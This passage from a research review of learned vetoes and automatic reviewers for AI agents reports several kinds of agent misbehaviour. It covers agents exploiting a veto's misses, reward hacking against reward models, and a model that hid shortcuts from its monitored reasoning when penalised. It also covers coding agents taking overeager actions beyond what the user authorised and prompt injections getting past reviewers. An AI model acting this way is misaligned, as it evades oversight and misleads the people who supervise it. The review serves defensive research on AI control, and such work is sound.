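- about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong verdicts,
- an added danger of about T^(−1/(n+1)) for each, and so
- a total added danger of about T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The number of questions is about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both the added danger and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero as T grows, as required.

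### Irreversible environments with rewards

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough to make an agent useful, so the 2025 paper also examines whether the learner can earn as much reward as the overseer. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without help.

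Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the learner with a good policy only in the situations that the learner reaches. By that standard, a learner in Hell does perfectly, since no action there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead run the overseer's policy on its own from the same starting point and compare its total reward with the learner's, so a learner that enters Hell loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

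Plaut and colleagues show that the same algorithm works here without modification, even though it never observes the rewards. Local generalisation now means that using the overseer's answer from a similar situation must lead to a similar distribution of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total loss is at most about T times the added danger, or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets.

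For large n, however, the exponent is very close to 1. The table shows the guarantees for a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Questions | 32,000 (3.2% of steps) | 534,000 (53%) |
| Added chance of catastrophe | 3.2% | 53% |
| Reward lost, out of a possible 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the learner may ask about more than half of all steps and still have a 50% chance of disaster. It would need 10³³ steps to reach the percentages that one dimension gives after a million. This is because the number of questions needed to cover a space grows much faster in higher dimensions as the distance limit ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the number of questions on a line but multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten dimensions. A camera image or a coding agent's history has far more than ten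 dimensions, unless a compact description captures everything relevant to safety.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful for large n and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting from existing data would help considerably, because the learner would not have to ask questions across the whole space. A learned veto would have such data in the overseer's original record.

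### A changing agent and a fixed overseer

These theorems apply where the density-ratio bound fails, when a new agent makes a proposal that the old one never made. They hold when an opponent who knows everything that has happened so far chooses the next situation, so they cover an agent that keeps learning and even one that searches for the veto's weaknesses.

That protection is complete only for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. The version for VC dimension assumes that the situations are not too concentrated, and an agent that keeps returning to one weak spot, as in Road Runner, may violate that assumption.

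The overseer, on the other hand, must always give the same verdict in the same situation. A person whose criterion shifts during a long watch does not meet this requirement. An overseer whose standards change when a company adopts a new security policy also fails it, unless the description of the situation includes the policy in force.

The overseer also has to be competent, because the guarantee is relative to their verdicts. If those verdicts would lead to disaster with a probability of 10%, a regret of 3 percentage points allows a 13% probability. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supervise an application with almost perfect safety, it may be better not to build it.

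### Questions for a noisy overseer

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) covers selective sampling, in which the learner asks an expert for labels only on chosen inputs as they arrive. The expert can be inconsistent, answering at random with probabilities that depend on the situation. The learner tries to match the answer the expert gives most often in each situation.

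Let m(x) be the probability that the overseer blocks x minus the probability that they allow it. The margin is |m(x)|, which is close to zero where the overseer is undecided. The learner estimates m(x) and computes Δ(x), the largest difference between that estimate and the value given by any model still consistent with past answers. It asks the overseer when the absolute value of the estimate is at most Δ(x), because one of those models might then predict the opposite verdict.

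An estimate of 0.6 corresponds to the overseer blocking about 80% of the time. With Δ = 0.3, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the overseer usually blocks and the learner doesn't need to ask. With Δ = 0.7, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner asks.

The proof shows that, with high probability, whenever the learner doesn't ask the overseer, its verdict is the one the overseer would usually give, so all its errors occur on steps where it asks. In the paper's algorithms, the learner acts before it gets the answer, so those errors still do damage. To guard against irreversible harm, a veto system could run the same check before acting and, whenever it would ask, wait for the overseer's answer. The remaining mistakes would then be the overseer's own. Sekhari and colleagues do not propose this, and their theorems limit total errors and lost reward, not the chance of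 catastrophe.

It needs no local generalisation, but it can need a great many questions. The number depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of situations can keep surprising a learner that knows the earlier answers. If the margin is always at least ε and the class contains M models, the number of questions is roughly

(eluder dimension) × ln(M)/ε².

With a million models, an eluder dimension of 10 and a margin of 0.5, this comes to about 550, ignoring constants and logarithms, and it hardly grows with the length of the run. But the eluder dimension of a finite class can be as large as M − 1. In the example with the hidden stretch, it is unlimited, because any part of the line the learner has not asked about could contain the stretch. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

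The method extends to imitation learning, where the learner's actions affect which states come next. As in Sriraman and colleagues' analysis, learning only from a noisy expert's recorded demonstrations can take exponentially many episodes, here about 2^H for episodes of H steps, or a billion for 30 steps. The interactive method avoids this growth, even if the environment's dynamics change between episodes. The expert has to be decisive only in states that a noise-free version of the expert would visit, which is realistic for an overseer who is sure of the corridor but has never thought about the loading dock. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the method performed as well as methods that don't choose when to ask, while asking far fewer questions.

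### Stopping when the dynamics change

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that can stop but has nobody to ask while it runs. The learner has complete recordings of an expert in a training environment, but its recordings from the environment where it will be used show only which states the expert passed through, not the expert's actions. The effects of actions can differ arbitrarily between the two environments. For example, a car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard if it can no longer work out from its training how to drive.

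Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows for experts who always act the same way in the same state.

1. Find every policy in a known class that matches the expert's actions in all the training recordings.
2. Choose one of them to control the system.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy for as long as all the validators agree with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

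The expert's own policy is among those that match the recordings, but the algorithm can't identify it. Using all of them as validators could make the system stop too often. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that a few are enough. In the argument, 100 policies are drawn at random from the same pool. One stands for the expert, and the other 99 act as validators. On any run, the chance that the expert's policy is the only one to disagree first is at most 1 in 100. A standard result from game theory extends this from random draws to the worst case. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run.

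The theorem limits both how often the system stops in the training environment and how much extra loss it causes before stopping in the new one. With a million candidate policies and 58,000 recordings of each kind, the first limit is about 7% of runs and the second about 28% of the maximum loss, with 95% confidence. If only a catastrophe counts as loss, the second limit allows up to 28 percentage points of added risk per run. Reducing that to one point would take about 46 million recordings of each kind. These are worst-case limits, but they are far too loose for a veto meant to prevent catastrophes.

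Goel and colleagues also analyse handing control to the expert instead of stopping. They score the whole run, including what happens after the handover, so a system that hands over only once disaster is unavoidable does badly. They extend the guarantee to experts whose policy is outside the class, but it weakens as it becomes more likely that even the best policy in the class will differ from the expert at some point in a run. Longer runs make such a difference more likely.

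The agent is part of the veto's environment because it produces the proposals, so replacing the agent is a change in dynamics of the kind the theorem allows. But the unlabelled recordings would have to show the new agent working under the human overseer, who would already be giving verdicts on its proposals. It would make more sense to record those verdicts and train on them. The method could save work where people already supervise the same agent elsewhere and their logs omit their decisions.

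## Keeping a learned veto accurate as the agent improves

An improving agent can make a learned veto less accurate in three ways. It reaches situations that the human never labelled, its training favours high-reward actions that the veto fails to block, and its plans may become too complicated for a person to judge. New labels from the overseer correct the first problem fairly well and the second less well. They don't help at all once the overseer can no longer tell which actions are dangerous.

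### A relabelling schedule for slow drift

If the agent changes slowly, a simple bound gives the time by which the human has to label again. It uses total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any set of situations:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

Total variation is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common.

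Suppose engineers measure the veto's error rate, ε, and then update the agent k times without changing the veto.

1. Let E be the set of situations in which the veto disagrees with the overseer. When the engineers measured it, the probability of E was ε.
2. If each update moves the distribution of situations by at most δ in total variation, k updates move it by at most kδ. The worst case is that every update moves it in the same direction.
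3. The probability of any set, including E, can therefore have risen by at most kδ.

The error rate after k updates is at most ε + kδ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, this bound reaches 0.002 after ten updates, so the human has to relabel within ten updates to keep it from going higher. Relabeling means judging a sample of the current agent's proposals, retraining the veto on them and measuring ε again. Unlike the bound based on the density ratio, this one still holds when the agent does something entirely new, as long as it does so rarely.

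The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the added errors could all be misses. If 1% of proposals are dangerous, an extra error rate of 0.001 could mean missing another tenth of them. The schedule also requires many labels. Confirming an error rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 labels with no errors. An agent that goes through 100,000 updates would need 10,000 such checks, or 30 million labels. At the Pong overseers' speed, labeling them would take about nine months of continuous work.

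### Why δ is hard to bound

Suppose an update changes the agent's action with probability at most η in any state. One changed action can lead to different states for the rest of the episode, so by step t the distribution of states may have shifted by as much as tη. This bound averages about 500η over a 1,000-step episode. In the worst case, keeping δ at 0.0001 would require an η of 0.0000002, or one changed action in five million.

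Training algorithms often limit the size of each update, but much more loosely. They usually limit the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL limit of 0.01 per action allows an η of up to 0.07. After about 14 steps, the bound on the distribution reaches 1, the largest possible total variation.

Most updates move the distribution much less than the worst case, but a small change in behaviour can still move it a lot. A delivery robot that learns to open one door changes its action in only one place, but it may then spend most of the day in rooms that nobody has labelled. A new model or a new tool can push δ close to 1 in one update.

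Measuring δ afterwards is also difficult. Engineers can train a classifier to distinguish old situations from new ones. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mix, the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.2. A better classifier might detect differences that this one missed, so the test can prove that the agent has drifted but can't rule drift out.

### Selection for misses

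Drift does the most damage when it leads towards the veto's mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's candidate actions is a rewarding miss, meaning a dangerous action that the veto allows and that earns more than any safe action. An agent that picks a candidate at random takes one of these 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 candidates takes one whenever at least one is available, which has a probability of

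1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

The table shows how this probability depends on the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Rewarding misses: 1 in 1,000 | Rewarding misses: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

The veto is the same in every row. If the agent searches a hundred times harder, engineers have to make the misses that earn it reward about a hundred times rarer to keep the risk constant.

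Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way over many episodes, which is how the Road Runner agent found its corner. A replacement rule that lets the agent choose again after a block can make the search easier, because each block gives the agent another chance to propose something the veto misses. The agent learns to repeat only the missed actions that earn reward, so removing the reward for a dangerous action can be as useful as improving the veto.

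### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers have measured this kind of selection most carefully in reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like a learned veto, the reward model stands in for a human after learning from a limited record. The selection is stronger than with a veto, because the language model is trained only to score highly, while an agent under a veto gains only from misses that help with its task.

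*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why a reward model must do more than fit the existing labels well. Optimisation can move the language model towards outputs that were rare or absent in the labelled data, and the reward model has to be reliable for those outputs too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when it isn't. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could get as many labels as they needed, and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised outputs against the imitations, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

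R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the imitation's score continues to rise.

More labels postpone the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 outputs. The largest gain in gold score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, M increases by a factor of 500, but √(ln M) increases by a factor of only 1.4.

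They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread in the quality of outputs, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is about ln(n) − 1, so the number of candidates that a set of labels can support grows at most in proportion to the number of labels. An agent that searches ten times harder would need at least ten times as many. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons are chosen in advance, and leave labels collected in response to the model's behaviour for future work.

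### Refreshing the model with new labels

Labels on the current model's outputs help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling and training, using a gold model to supply the labels. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original language model, which throws away any exploits learned in earlier rounds but also limits how far the model can improve.

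Some methods try to avoid collecting new human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons to match what the current model produces. This made the reward model more accurate on current outputs and led to a better final result. Like other reweighting methods, it can't correct for outputs that have no counterpart in the old comparisons.

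*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses current outputs, but the reward model itself sorts them into good and bad examples after filtering out ambiguous ones. If engineers refreshed a veto this way, the bad actions it most confidently allowed would enter the training set as "allow" examples. A baseline method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) requests new labels instead. In each round, it samples up to 200 runs of the current agent and selects for labeling the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Like other ensemble methods, it would overlook mistakes that all the models share.

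Even labels aimed at known exploits may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained language models on clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns the reward model favoured spread to most responses. Retraining the reward model on the patterns the researchers had discovered did not prevent this, and its accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding explicit penalties for these patterns and updating the list throughout training worked better. The models could then train for longer and gave better responses.

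In Road Runner, by contrast, correcting the labels prevented most of the deaths. The difference may be that the Atari network had one simple danger to learn, while a few examples of an exploit have little influence on a model of general human preferences. This suggests that engineers building a veto should write an explicit rule against each known exploit as well as adding it to the training data. But such a rule can't prevent the first harm, because engineers can write it only after the exploit has appeared in the agent's behaviour.

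### What a penalty teaches the agent

Unlike a veto, a penalty lets the action go ahead and only makes similar actions less likely in future. An agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by behaving just as badly in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case of this. A small training run that was not part of any production model accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

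In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The Atari Blocker combined a veto with a penalty. Removing the penalty would weaken the agent's incentive to find harmful actions the Blocker misses, but would not eliminate it, because those actions may earn a reward and blocked ones earn nothing. The Google case also suggests a risk for a veto that reads the agent's reasoning. If training penalizes that reasoning when the veto blocks an action, the reasoning may become less informative, and the veto will then miss more harmful actions even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

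Interventions can work without a penalty. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery controller took over whenever a simulated robot left a safe region. Three kinds of robot fell 21 to 255 times less often than with a standard training algorithm, and performed at least as well by the end. The controller's actions distort training if the algorithm treats them as the robot's own, so the method adjusts the robot's policy only on steps where the robot was in control. The results assume that the controller stays active after training, as a veto would have to.

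### Agreeing with the overseer and being right

The error rate ε measures faithfulness, meaning how often the veto agrees with the overseer. It does not measure how often the overseer is right. Let V*(x) be 1 if the proposed action really is unacceptably dangerous and 0 if it isn't, and let h be the overseer's own error rate, Pr[V(x) ≠ V*(x)]. Whenever the veto is wrong about the danger, either it disagrees with the overseer or the overseer is wrong too. So

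Pr[ V̂(x) ≠ V*(x) ] ≤ ε + h.

Relabelling reduces ε but leaves h unchanged. Suppose an overseer recognises 98% of the dangerous actions proposed by a beginner, but only 70% of those proposed by a more capable agent. The more capable agent's changes to a program may look harmless in each file and cause damage only in combination. A veto that copies this overseer perfectly has an ε of zero in both cases, but its true miss rate rises from 2% to 30%. A test set labelled by the same overseer would not reveal this increase.

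Training also selects for the overseer's own mistakes. If the agent benefits from actions that people wrongly approve, a veto that accurately imitates them lets those actions through, and training makes them more common. To estimate h, engineers need cases whose correct answer doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement. They can run proposed actions on a disposable copy of the system and check for damage, or plant actions already known to be dangerous.

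### AI assistance for human labels

An AI assistant could help overseers with actions they find hard to judge. Most of the evidence comes from quiz-like tasks with known answers, and the benefit depends on what the assistant shows them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human ratings for just those sentences brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the raters search results and quotations that the AI had found raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%.

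On the same 280 sentences, the evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct and made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. For a veto, this favours showing the overseer which files a command would change rather than a prediction that the command is safe.

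By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) criticises standard methods of dividing work between people and AI for treating human ability as fixed. Engineers would need to retest an assistant as the overseers and the agent improve.

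*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains in a wider test of 1,886 questions on subjects such as general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, and the improvement on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with some subjects but not with any of the three tests of deception, which most resemble overseeing an agent that may be hiding something.

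Debate is another form of assistance, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Each question had only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. A vote among several people, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3%. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a one-round debate had no significant effect on raters' accuracy.

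Replacing the person with a weaker AI judge gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate did best of the methods tested but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Assistance may therefore delay the point at which an agent becomes too capable for its overseer, but there is little evidence that it can prevent this.

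### When to relabel

Engineers can relabel at fixed intervals, when they detect drift, or continuously on a random sample. To compare these schedules, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Under the fixed schedule, people label 3,000 of one day's actions every 30 days. Under the random schedule, they label 100 randomly chosen actions every day, which adds up to the same number of labels. The invented figures below show how long each schedule would take to produce labels on a new problem.

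| What changes | Fixed interval | Drift detection | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts using a new tool for 20% of its actions | 15 days on average | Same day | Same day, but only 20 labels a day |
| The agent exploits one miss 10 times a day | About 16 days | Possibly never | About 10 days |
| The overseer stops recognising a kind of danger | Never | Never | Never |

Labelling at a fixed interval is easy to plan and has a guarantee when δ is small and known, but a large update may come the day after a round of labelling. Drift detection responds quickly when a new tool suddenly makes a fifth of the agent's actions look different. But an exploit that accounts for 10 actions in 10,000 moves the distribution by only about 0.001, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A detector sensitive enough to detect it would raise many false alarms.

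Random samples can find exploits that look ordinary, but they are slow. By the time a sample first includes the exploit in the table, the agent has used it about 100 times on average. A combined schedule would label random samples continuously and add a large batch of labels whenever the detector raises an alarm.

Before releasing a planned update, engineers can collect labels on the new agent's actions instead of waiting for drift. They leave the old agent in control, have the new one propose an action at each step without carrying it out, and ask the overseer to label the proposals. This reveals new actions in familiar states at no risk, but it misses the states that only the new agent would reach, so the overseer also has to supervise the new agent directly for its first period of use.

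## Automatic reviewers that replace human approval of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Some commands can destroy a database or publish private code, so agents have usually paused before each risky one to let the user, acting as overseer, approve or veto it. In 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for its agent Claude Code, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex. Both are automatic reviewers that make most of these decisions in place of the user.

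Both reviewers do the job of a learned veto, but each uses a general-purpose language model that applies written rules. Neither company describes its reviewer as trained to imitate users. Evidence on how people answer approval requests suggests that imitating them would have worked badly.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

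Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget. A person can read five requests carefully but is likely to approve the three-hundredth out of habit, so asking more often can make oversight worse.

People also seem to become less critical of agents over months of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The figures don't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, so some may have been justified.

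Even an alert user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not which files it would change. Some incidents involved both.

### What the reviewers check

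According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code handles each proposed action in this order.

1. It applies the user's own permission rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to a classifier.

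Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that by default limits which folders it can change and blocks network access. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. A separate reviewer agent decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instruction file | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
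| After a denial | The agent gets a reason and can try a safer approach | The agent gets a reason and must find a safer approach or ask the user |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Claude Code goes back to asking the user | Codex stops the current turn |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. It also withholds the results of commands, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that including both kinds of text made the classifier worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When given only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

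Auto-review receives more context, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, although it rarely does.

Claude Code asks a human in a few other cases, such as when the user's rules require a prompt or a tool needs the user's personal consent. Users of both systems can look through recent denials and let the agent retry one. In Codex, the user's permission covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

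In March, if no human was available to ask, Claude Code ended a run when it reached the limit on denials. It now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

### Rules in prose

Claude Code's classifier has fixed instructions with room for custom entries. The fixed part explains how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. The custom entries list trusted places, actions to block and exceptions. Anthropic's configuration guide advises users to write these entries in ordinary language, as they would describe their systems to a new engineer.

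Some rules, such as the one against sending private data outside the organisation, apply whatever the user says. The user can override others by asking for the exact action they prohibit. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a branch's shared history, but a direct request to force-push that branch does.

Auto-review also follows a written policy, which organisations and individual users can adapt. According to OpenAI, the policy lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

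Human decisions play a small part in Anthropic's system. Employees' denials supplied some of the cases in a test set that engineers used to adjust the classifier. This is very different from training a model on a record of users' verdicts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system closer to a learned veto. It predicts whether a user will share a piece of data, based on that user's past decisions and those of similar users. Imitation makes sense for that task because whether to share personal data is largely a matter of preference.

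### How often Claude Code's classifier is wrong

The classifier described in March worked in two stages. First, a model gave a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chose to block, it looked at the same information again and reasoned about it before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
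|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the rate of misses on these actions. Raising the threshold of a learned veto also reduces false alarms and increases misses.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, so it excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

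Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully. Whether auto mode's classifier reviews actions better than most people do depends on how carefully they check.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

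The testers worked in a constructed environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. This could bias the result either way, because people may be more careful under evaluation but less careful with a test project than with their own code. The planted commands may have been easy for the classifier to catch, because a command inserted at random is unlikely to match anything the user asked for. Overeager actions are harder to catch because they usually serve the user's goal. The published results do not include a false-alarm rate for the testers.

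The tired human testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Having these testers check everything the classifier approved would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

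### How OpenAI compared its reviewer with users

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI staff use Auto-review. They illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by Codex:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720, or 99%.
- It denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about three.

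Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. More generally, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review would approve 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in March 2026. This measures false alarms but is a poor test for misses, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. It also counts every user approval as correct, so denying a dangerous request that a user had approved out of habit would lower the score.

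The tests for misses used mostly artificial cases. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions (a 9.7% miss rate) and 99.3% of attempts to make the agent run an attacker's code or leak data through prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads. The 9.7% rate doesn't show that Auto-review is safer than Claude Code's classifier, whose 17% miss rate came from real actions.

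A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives an idea of how much protection each reviewer adds. Prompt injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts on Codex with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

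### Routine approvals as training data

A veto trained on the testers' clicks that imitated them perfectly would have an error rate ε of zero, but it would miss 86% of the planted commands. If it were trained only on clicks from late in a session, it would miss about 95%. By the same measure, Anthropic's actual classifier would have a high error rate, because it disagreed with the testers on 806 of the 1,053 commands, nearly always by blocking something they had approved.

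Claude Code's users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, so a model that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. The 3% they reject are not reliable "block" labels. If ten of every 10,000 prompts were dangerous and users noticed them as rarely as the testers did, users would reject 300 prompts, of which one or two would be dangerous. Users would make most of the other rejections for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

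Systems that adapt to a user's approvals can make the problem worse. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding assistant that infers how much independence a user wants. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it started checking in less often and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. That is reasonable if the user trusts the agent, but a tired user could approve just as often, and the assistant would then ask for even less oversight. In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Hedwig* limits the damage with fixed rules that keep checks in place for high-risk work, such as changes to security-sensitive files.

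Other human decisions are probably better labels. Users reject plans much more often than commands, which suggests that they read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption takes more thought than a routine click, though it has the same problems with delay and silence as a takeover in HG-DAgger. Engineers could also pay people to judge a small number of actions without time pressure and show them what each command would change.

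### What denials can teach

In OpenAI's illustration, a person was consulted about three of the 10,000 actions, all of which the reviewer had denied. The user's answers can therefore correct mistaken denials. Any mistaken approvals would be among the 713 actions that went ahead without anyone being asked, so the user's answers can't reveal them.

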